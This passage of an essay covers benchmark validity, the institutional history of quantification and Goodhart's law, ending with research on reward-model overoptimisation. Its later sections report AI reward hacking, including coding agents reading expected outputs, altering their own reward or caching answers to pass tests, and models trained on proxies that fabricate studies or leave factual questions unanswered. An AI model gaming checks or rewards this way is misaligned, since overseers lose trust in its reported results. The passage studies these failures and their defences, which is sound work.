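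If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmark or the theory would have to be revised. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than the theory. That is reasonable for people, whom the theory describes, but a language model's abilities may be arranged differently, and a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never find this out.

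### From 90% to "reasons better"

Suppose model A correctly answers 90% of 500 mathematics word problems and model B correctly answers 84%. A's developer announces that A reasons better. Under Kane's approach, this claim breaks down into four inferences.

The step from the answers to the score requires that the percentages reflect correct and incorrect answers. The developer should check a sample of the marking by hand and give both models the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong format may get no credit. This risk is serious. On four benchmarks where format mattered, Desai and colleagues' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with an earlier project's rankings of the same models, compared with 0.74 on ten others.

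*From these problems to others like them.* If the 500 problems are a random sample, the standard error of the 6-point difference is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 500), or about 2.1 points, so luck in the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the difference. But if some of the problems were in A's training data, that could explain its lead, and the calculation can't rule this out. The best evidence would be A keeping its lead on new problems written after both models were finished.

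*From word problems to mathematics.* A should also do better on proofs, textbook exercises and reworded versions of the same problems. Bean and colleagues point out that exams without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them would not show how well models handle awkward numbers. A's lead on tidy school problems might not hold elsewhere.

*From mathematics to reasoning.* This is the weakest step. The developer has to say what reasoning is, and then show that A also leads on reasoning tasks without mathematics, such as planning or legal cases. A's lead should be smaller on tests of plain knowledge, since otherwise A may just have learned more. Current benchmarks separate reasoning from knowledge poorly, so this evidence would be hard to get from them. Examining the mistakes would also help. Cronbach and Meehl note that if students often misread the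 questions on a mathematics test, a low score means something different. If most of B's 30 extra mistakes came from misreading or slips in arithmetic, the scores would be poor evidence that A reasons better.

Salaudeen and colleagues stress that the earlier steps still hold if the last one fails. The developer could still say that A is better at mathematics, or at least at problems of this kind, and that may be enough for someone who needs such problems solved.

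### Giving human tests to AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers can't avoid much of this work by borrowing tests that psychologists have already validated, because the evidence for a human test applies only to people. In the same way, a reading of 0 from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

Psychologists have a formal condition for moving a test from one group to another, called *measurement invariance*. In a simple model, the answer to item i is

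Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ (the *loading*) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Invariance requires that two test takers with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Repeating five digits, one of Binet's tests for seven-year-olds, fails this badly for computers. The item has a useful loading among children, but any computer can store five digits, however little else it can do.

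A model can get a human-looking score on a personality test by accident. Suppose it agrees strongly with every statement, giving 5 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 1, so the average is 3. Human averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model appears to have an ordinary personality even though it has contradicted itself. Sühr and colleagues report that some models do answer this way. They want researchers to make predictions that could fail, such as that factor loadings will be the same in models as in people, before attributing a trait to a model.

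Invariance may not hold between two models either. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so in a plain average law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's score considerably, but few people would say the training had made the model more intelligent.

An exam result also supports broader conclusions about a person than about a model, because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who passes the bar exam almost certainly knows not to invent court cases, so there is no need to test for it. Sühr and colleagues cite three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. They link such incidents to publicity about models passing exams, but they report no evidence that exam results influenced these lawyers.

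Sühr and colleagues would prefer new constructs for the ways models actually differ, while Freiesleben would start from human constructs because readers will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. But Freiesleben also expects the human theory to need revision for language models, and Sühr and colleagues accept that some human constructs may carry over if the evidence supports it. Neither would accept a score on a human test as enough evidence. However, a claim that a model can pass a particular exam needs no theory of the mind, provided the model took the exam under fair conditions.

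### Whether anyone has time for this

A developer could reasonably object that validation is too slow. Leading models had nearly mastered GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, about two years after its release, when a psychologist's usual programme of trials, norms and follow-up studies would barely have begun. Sühr and colleagues concede that models may change too fast for anyone to define the population a test should represent.

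Some of the work is quicker than this suggests. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on an advanced AI chip, which a hundred chips could finish in half a day. They found similar patterns when they separately analysed models released before and after October 2024, so such results may still hold after the tested models are replaced. Because they published their data, the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. Checking whether scores predict useful work would take longer, because people have to do the work or judge it.

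Developers could also point out that psychologists seldom meet these standards themselves. According to Schimmack, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. The limited evidence suggests that only about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales reflects what they are meant to measure, though these figures come mostly from questionnaires about personality and similar traits, not from ability tests. Psychology's record shows that a field can publish for decades without validating its measures, but Schimmack regards this as a crisis, and it does little to justify the same practice in AI research.

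The amount of evidence a score needs depends on how people use it. A team choosing between two versions of its own model can rely on a rough benchmark and correct a mistake the next week. A mislabelled benchmark could do more harm under the European Union's AI Act, which treats benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier legal duties. The objection about speed is weak for announcements, because a developer who lacks evidence that a model "reasons better" can immediately write that it "solves more of these mathematics problems".

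## The view that institutions give numbers their authority

Funders, journalists and investors rely on benchmark scores, though only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that the scores measured the intended ability. Mental tests likewise spread through American schools while psychologists were still arguing about what the tests measured. Historians and sociologists explain this by looking at the institutions that use the numbers. An official who must defend a decision to people who distrust officials is safer with a figure from a fixed rule than with an expert's opinion, even if the opinion is better.

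### Engineers under suspicion

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, made the best-known case for this view in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. The Corps came to rely on *cost-benefit analysis*, which puts a dollar value on all of a project's expected benefits and costs and compares the totals. Porter (2007) points out in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers practised it before economists took it up, and that the demand for it came from politics.

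According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little reason to standardise its methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required that a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed its costs. Members of Congress liked to vote for dams in their own districts, and the rule gave them a way to refuse some. Porter, quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), saw the act as a heroic attempt by Congress to control "its own bad habits".

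From about 1940, utility companies and railroads attacked the Corps's figures. The Corps also quarrelled with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who should build Pine Flat Dam in California. The Corps classed the dam mainly as flood control and the Bureau mainly as irrigation. The classification mattered to local farmers because irrigation law made them repay part of the cost. In 1950 a committee of federal agencies proposed common rules for such calculations.

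A common rule makes the figures harder to bend, but somebody has to choose the rule. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. Analysts count a future dollar as worth less than a present one, so they discount the benefits at some interest rate r:

present value = 500,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^(−50)) ÷ r

At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth $12.9 million and the dam passes. At 5%, they are worth $9.1 million and it fails. But if every project has to use the same rate, an official can't favour one district by picking a lower rate for it. In Porter's account, the method was meant to provide this regularity and the public evidence of fairness that came with it.

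Two remarks by a veteran of both agencies, in an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, fit Porter's argument well. The veteran doubted that later refinements had improved the answers, but said that "at least it looks better". The veteran also said that a congressman with a project in his own district cares less about the ratio than a colleague elsewhere who doesn't want to pay for the project.

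But the numbers don't always calm a dispute. In the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, people have fought over flood control for more than a century. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cost-benefit studies there added to the deadlock.

### The army psychologists and DARPA

Porter's argument fits Binet's work in Paris quite well, since Binet wanted a method to replace the contradictory certificates of doctors. It fits the American army's testing programme less well. The Corps of Engineers was an established body of experts whose critics forced it to show its calculations, whereas the psychologists of 1917 were newcomers who offered test scores hoping to be useful and gain standing. Many officers remained suspicious of them, and the army ended the programme soon after the war. Schools used the scores for longer. A principal who had to sort hundreds of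 pupils could point to a test result if parents objected.

DARPA's speech programme is a closer match. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarking arose there because John Pierce's attack had left the field in a weak position. If sceptics complained, funders could at least show them a falling error rate. Benchmarking also had a precedent in the 1960s, when computer buyers used standard test problems to justify expensive new machines.

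But Campolo also reports that researchers who had resented being graded were soon grading themselves as often as they could. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to a "gambling game" and called it "addictive". Funders' distrust explains why the scores were introduced, but not why researchers ran the tests when no funder was watching.

The speech scores also had a firmer basis than the Corps's ratios. NIST could compare a system's transcript with what the speaker had said, whereas the Corps had to forecast decades of floods and harvests. Some of the authority of DARPA's numbers therefore came from their accuracy.

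### People who change to suit the number

A ranking can also gain authority by changing what it ranks, an effect that sociologists call *reactivity*. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how American law schools responded to the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which has ranked graduate and professional schools every year since 1990. The factors in the ranking include a survey of reputation, students' scores on the LSAT (the law school admission test) and graduates' employment.

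Many schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores. Careers staff spent more time tracking down the job status of every graduate and less time giving advice. Many schools also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for people at other schools who might fill in the reputation survey. One dean threw them straight into the recycling. One school can rise only if another falls, so if all schools spend more on brochures, they may end up about where they started, with less money for teaching.

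A difference of a tenth of a point on one criterion can change a school's rank. Administrators know that this difference means little, but applicants and employers act on it. If a school drops in rank and strong applicants go elsewhere, its next class will be weaker, and the lower rank will then be correct.

Espeland and Sauder acknowledge an argument for rankings, that families face an expensive choice with little first-hand knowledge. Their evidence includes many interviews with administrators, most of whom disliked the rankings, so it is a better guide to where the money and time went than to whether students learned less. They also note that business schools, which appear in rankings from half a dozen prominent media outlets, have more freedom than law schools. This suggests that much of the pressure comes from having a single dominant ranking.

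The philosopher Ian Hacking also argued that people given a label may change in response to it, and that experts may then revise the label to fit the changed people. He called this a *looping effect*, and his most detailed example was multiple personality. Psychiatrists had reported very few cases before the 1970s, but there were thousands after some famous cases and official recognition of the diagnosis in 1980. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and doctors had begun to look for large numbers of them. Some clinicians replied that they had become better at detecting a neglected illness. Hacking's account doesn't require that patients were pretending, and it explains more easily than theirs does why the typical case changed along with the number of cases.

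The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson reported a related effect with IQ in 1968. They told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress, but they had picked the names at random. A year later, the named first-graders had gained about 27 IQ points and their classmates 12. The named second-graders also gained clearly more than their classmates, but from the third grade up there was little or no difference. Later studies have mostly found much smaller effects of teachers' expectations. A label from a test can therefore affect later scores, but probably not enough to explain most of the differences between pupils.

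### A faster and narrower field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks changed the whole of AI research because the people who build programs responded to how those programs were ranked. They distinguish two ways a science can judge its work. In *organic* evaluation, researchers review each other's papers and, over years, take up some ideas and drop others. They weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost, and how much a method explains. In *formal* evaluation, someone fixes one measure in advance, and the result is available at once. Medicine uses formal evaluation for clinical trials, but usually alongside a slower basic science, whereas AI researchers made it their main test of progress.

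Koch and Peterson studied archives and interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical model to estimate how quickly researchers were publishing on each approach and when the rate changed.

Until about 2012, several approaches were popular at different times. Decision trees were easy to interpret, and support vector machines had attractive mathematical guarantees. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. In 2013, publication on neural networks rose sharply. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. Tables of accuracy scores largely replaced the older plots. Koch and Peterson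 call the result a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which gives large harvests but reduces variety.

They argue that if a paper needs a record score to be published, the safest project for a researcher's career is a small change to the method that holds the record. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed some improvement while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that large neural networks are hard to understand, and therefore hard to judge except by their scores. The networks' success therefore made the field more dependent on benchmarks.

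The publication counts can't explain why the field narrowed when it did. Graphics chips and very large datasets became available in the same years, and Koch and Peterson attribute much of the narrowing to them and to the wealth of companies such as Google and Facebook. Benchmarks had coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years before 2012, so they can't have produced a monoculture by themselves. It seems more likely that they sped up a change the new hardware had made possible.

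Defenders of benchmarks reply that the narrowed field produced the advances. Koch and Peterson largely agree, arguing that commercial tasks and narrow scoring brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than the earlier decades of free exploration had. Hardt finds the claim that benchmarks serve big companies persuasive, but in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* he still calls the success of benchmarks in driving progress "undeniable". In 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared work on neural networks to alchemy. Yann LeCun answered that giving up working methods for lack of a theory is like searching for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

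This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the narrowing was simply a mistake, but nobody has tried other methods with similar money and effort, so we don't know how well they would have done. The reply also assumes that accuracy is what the field most needed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but Koch and Peterson point out that its predictions don't explain how a protein folds. The predictions may be enough for a drug developer, but not for a biologist who wants to know the mechanism.

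### Who makes the tests

In an earlier project, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted which datasets researchers used. They drew on Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their data and programs. Koch (2023), summarizing the project in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, gives the total as 43,140 papers. From 2015 to 2020, the typical research community, such as the people working on one kind of image task, increasingly concentrated its work on a few datasets. Communities made datasets for their own tasks but tended to prefer ones borrowed from other tasks. Language researchers borrowed less and made more of their own.

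About twelve of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. Koch and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every institution's datasets get equal use and close to 1 if one institution's datasets get all of it. It had risen above 0.80. If the twelve had split half of all use equally, and the other 388 had split the rest equally, the coefficient would have been only about 0.47, so use was also very uneven within these groups.

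This is partly because good datasets are expensive. Koch suggested another reason in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose the famous one because reviewers will recognise it. Koch also stressed that the study had measured only the risk of distorted progress, not whether any distortion had occurred.

Company announcements look quite different. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that eleven leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Developers also described the same benchmark as testing different abilities, sometimes from one release to the next. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because researchers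 need a familiar dataset to get a paper accepted, while companies can pick whichever scores show their models at their best.

Industry employed 43.9% of the people who wrote these benchmarks, and universities employed 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, industry's share was 64.5%. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that come with many models, so their figures reflect what developers publicize, and developers probably run many other tests privately. Even so, this is very different from the situation Porter described. DARPA had NIST score the systems because it didn't want to rely on researchers' own accounts of their progress. In a launch announcement, the developer chooses the tests, and people in its own industry wrote many of them.

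### Values in the choice of tasks

Whoever makes a test also decides what counts as doing well. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that IQ tests and AI benchmarks both contain ethical choices that look purely technical. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats intelligence as a *thick concept*, meaning one that both describes and praises, as "healthy" and "open-minded" do. The people who choose the tasks for an intelligence test therefore have to decide which abilities are worth having.

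Choosing how to weight tasks involves the same kind of decision. Suppose model A scores 90% on answering questions and 60% on detecting abusive language, while model B scores 80% on both. With equal weights, B leads 80 to 75. If question answering counts three times as much, A leads 82.5 to 80. Further testing can't show which weights are right, because that depends on what people want the models for.

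Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values also shape the standards of evidence. Psychologists often defend IQ by showing that it predicts health, education and success at work, outcomes they chose because people care about them. How much evidence to demand is also partly an ethical question, since misclassifying a child does more harm than misclassifying a photograph.

Early choices can then reinforce themselves. If schools give more teaching to pupils with high scores, those pupils will do better on the next test. If the popular benchmarks suit neural networks, then neural networks attract money, software and researchers, and rival methods fall further behind. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark builders to state such choices openly. They praise HELM, a collection of tests for language models whose creators explain why they included each task and report several measures besides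 accuracy. Reporting several measures makes it harder to name a single winner, which is a drawback for someone who has to choose one model.

Scores are still matters of fact, not opinion. In the example above, A's 90% is a fact about A whether or not anyone values question answering. Values come in when someone decides to measure it, and again when someone calls A the more intelligent model.

### Whether a number's history counts against it

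Explaining why an institution adopted a number does not show that the number is wrong. A ministry might choose an accurate measure for purely political reasons. Philosophers call it the *genetic fallacy* to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. The history does affect how much anyone should infer from the fact that a measure is widely used. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is accurate, given adoption = odds before × P(adopted | accurate) ÷ P(adopted | inaccurate)

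Here P(adopted | accurate) is the chance that institutions adopt a measure if it is accurate. Suppose someone thinks a measure has a 50% chance of being accurate. If institutions adopt 90% of accurate measures and 10% of inaccurate ones, learning that they adopted this one raises that chance to 90%. If they adopt 90% of accurate measures and 80% of inaccurate ones, because either kind will end an argument, it rises only to 53%. Where Porter's account applies, it therefore removes a reason to trust a number but gives no reason to think the number false. It does not affect direct evidence, such as NIST's hidden recordings.

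Reactivity is a more serious problem, because it can distort the direct evidence. The view that ranking and prediction justify measures implies that a law school ranking is good if it predicts graduates' careers. But employers also read the ranking, and if they prefer applicants from highly ranked schools, it will predict careers even if it has nothing to do with how well the schools teach.

Researchers can avoid this with an intelligence test by withholding pupils' scores from teachers and parents, then comparing the scores with the pupils' marks a few years later, but they can't do the same with a ranking that a magazine publishes every year.

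## The view that using a measure as a target spoils it

Law schools that bid for students with high LSAT scores could rise in the rankings without teaching law any better. People usually explain such cases with *Goodhart's law*, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording is an anthropologist's version of the economist Charles Goodhart's remark about money, and a psychologist had already said something similar about social statistics.

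### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, and his 1975 remark was about monetary policy. Governments hoped to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money, because money and spending had moved together in the past. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". McIntyre (2000) gives the usual explanation, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, commercial banks can offer another that customers use in the same way. The amount of money in the restricted deposits is then a poor measure of how much people can spend.

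The psychologist was Donald Campbell, who had earlier worked out the convergent and discriminant checks with Fiske. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". So the number gets less accurate and the work itself gets worse. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints. The figure could also rise when a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

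Campbell also described an experiment in Texarkana where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. When people objected, the contractors replied, as a strict operationist might have, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

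The famous wording comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted a line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connects the wording with examinations. Strathern argued that the more people expect a certain exam performance, the less the exam distinguishes one student from another.

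Campbell published early versions of his idea from 1969, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that he arguably preceded Goodhart. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) describes Campbell's and Goodhart's discoveries as independent. The three versions also differ in strength. Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote "the more", while Strathern's sentence is unqualified.

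### Four ways a target can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. *Selection on error* (their term is "regressional") happens whenever someone picks the highest scores on an imperfect measure. If a school gives a scholarship to the top scorer among 100 pupils, the winner is usually both able and lucky on the day. The same applies when a developer tries 100 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score. In both cases the winning score is probably too high, even if nobody has tried to exploit the test.

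With *extreme values* ("extremal"), a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Children who read aloud faster usually understand more, but the fastest reader in a large school district may be ignoring the meaning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a program that rates a language model's answers. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the program may keep rating longer answers higher well past the point where extra words help.

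*Mistaken causes* ("causal") lead people to act on something that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Pupils' scores on two tests may agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains the whole class in test technique can raise both scores without teaching any more of the subject. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an AI case that seems to fit, in which researchers trained a legal model on a proxy reward. Careful lawyers tend both to cite cases and to be right, but citing more cases doesn't make an answer right. After training, the model's answers had more citations and legal phrases and were 86 words longer on average, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

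The Texarkana school contractors are an example of *deliberate gaming* ("adversarial"), in which someone with different goals exploits the measure. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have also earned rewards without doing the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, therefore stops them from reading the expected outputs or changing their own reward. It also generates new inputs at grading time, because a program could otherwise store its answers during the correctness check and return them in the speed test.

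A high score on a weak test does not show whether a model exploited the test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) identified 28 coding tasks whose tests accepted a wrong fix written by an AI attacker. Models' pass rate on these tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Some models may have exploited the tests, but weak tests also accept honest mistakes.

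### The best of a hundred

Selection on error is the easiest mechanism to put into numbers. Suppose that

proxy score = true quality + error

where true quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the best proxy score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

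To find the winner's true quality, we multiply the proxy score by the share of its variance that comes from true quality:

expected true quality = proxy score × Var(quality) ÷ (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half, so on average the winner's true quality is about 1.8 and the other half of its score is luck.

| Candidates | Best proxy score | Its true quality | True quality of the best candidate |
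|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The share in the formula is the test's reliability. At a reliability of 0.96, someone with an IQ score of 145 has an expected true score of about 143, so the difference between the two is small for a good test.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest. Anyone who expected a true quality of 3.5 gets only 1.8, but that is far better than the 0 a random choice would give, and selecting from more candidates still helps.

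The proxy does get worse at distinguishing between the top candidates. In this example, its correlation with true quality is 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that for bell curves like these, the correlation shrinks toward zero as selection gets stricter, while the true quality of those selected keeps rising. They call this the benign form of the law. Strathern's complaint that exams stop distinguishing between students can therefore be correct even when treating the exam as a target helps students.

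### When a few errors are enormous

This favorable result depends on how the error is distributed. Under a bell curve, an error of 2 is fairly common and an error of 10 almost never happens. A *heavy-tailed* error is also usually small, but it is occasionally enormous. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

In another case, true quality is distributed as before, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error will typically be around 100, and the second largest will be tens of points lower. True quality hardly ever falls outside the range from −4 to 4, so the selected candidate is almost always the one with the largest error. Its true quality averages about 0, the same as that of a candidate drawn at random. With only ten candidates, the largest error is usually 3 or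 4, and true quality still affects the choice. Stricter selection therefore improves true quality at first, but the gain later disappears.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general for independent errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality. They also examine a common safeguard, in which developers penalise a model during training for its *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the original model's. If the reward has a heavy tail, a model could on rare occasions produce a vastly overrated answer, which would raise its average reward a lot but its KL divergence very little.

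Quality can even fall below its starting level if the errors are not independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst candidates have the largest errors, so strict selection drives true quality to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues checked the rewards from two open models and found that they looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so they can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but cheating that earns full marks has the same effect. If one entry in a thousand is copied from the answer key and no honest entry scores above 60%, a copied entry will almost certainly win a contest with 10,000 entries.

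### Gao's experiments

To train a chatbot, developers often have people compare pairs of its answers. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to earn higher rewards, using the reward as a proxy for human judgement. By 2022, researchers had often noticed that raising the reward too far made answers worse, but they had seldom measured the effect because doing so required a huge number of new human ratings.

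Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed. They either generated n answers and kept the one the proxy rated highest (*best-of-n*) or used reinforcement learning to change the language model itself.

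They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 100 answers gives a divergence of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. The gold score, R, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. When d reached 5, the gold score would be back to 0, although the proxy score would still be rising. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

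Larger proxies and more training comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping optimisation early. If the proxy's errors had followed a bell curve, selecting answers by proxy score would have kept raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in gold score mainly to extreme values, meaning that optimisation had produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They thought their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately. Because the gold model was a program, the experiment could not show what happens when people's ratings differ from what they want.

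### What later work has added

Researchers have since found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested gentle optimisation against real human ratings. They predicted the gain as

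gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n curve, with B in place of −β. A depends on how well the proxy agrees with people overall, and B on how the gain curves as selection moves toward the answers the proxy scores highest. Two proxies with the same average correlation can therefore give different results. The forecasts worked up to a divergence of 0.10, which is less than the divergence from choosing the better of two answers (0.19), so we can't tell from them whether harder optimisation would end in a collapse.

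The amount of data used to train a proxy limits how far it can safely be optimised. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly with √(ln M) or √KL, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once KL exceeds ln M, further optimisation mostly selects for differences that the data can't confirm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

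Some recent experiments show a decline like the one in 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using an AI judge to mark answers against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step made the marking harder to exploit. The stronger judge's science score then averaged 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used, though it still fell well below its peak.

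Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that true quality levelled off rather than collapsing under a standard KL penalty, but 41–66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in quality. What the models learned depended on what each proxy rewarded. Models trained on one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of tests, though they had already done so in 83–95% before this training. Models trained on the other, which rewarded a show of diligence, left 67–98% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

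Both proxies also failed to penalise models for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, but this behaviour did not become more common, because neither proxy rewarded it. Failing to penalise a fault may do little harm if the fault does not raise the score.

### When a target stays useful

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks without conditions, arguing that once developers optimise for a benchmark, its correlation with ability weakens. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) says Khalaf and colleagues established that true reward inevitably declines. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says Khalaf's results cover several patterns, including steady improvement. It also points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so no amount of selection can do harm.

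ImageNet is a difficult case for the unconditional law that a benchmark stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers competed on it for years, yet models mostly kept their ranking on newly collected photographs. Their scores fell, but the ranking was still useful. It probably held because a mislabelled photograph lowers most models' scores by about the same amount, which leaves their order largely unchanged. Researchers also had few ways to raise the score that were easier than building a system that recognised more pictures.

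A target is safer when the easiest way to raise the score is also a way to reach the goal. Random mistakes in marking matter less than mistakes that someone can repeat on purpose. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites work suggesting that training can tolerate noisy checkers, and other work finding that the error rate did not predict the effects of systematic errors. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of answers at random, a model can learn little from those errors. But if it always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, training can make such answers common.

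Manheim proposes both bringing measures closer to the goal and stopping people from exploiting the remaining gap. Developers can also retrain the proxy on new human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says this slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. Wang and colleagues tried random audits, which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and penalised the model when the two differed greatly. When they audited 20% of answers instead of 2%, and reduced the penalties to keep the expected penalty the same, an independent judge's ratings improved. Rare audits with heavy penalties did barely better than no audits.

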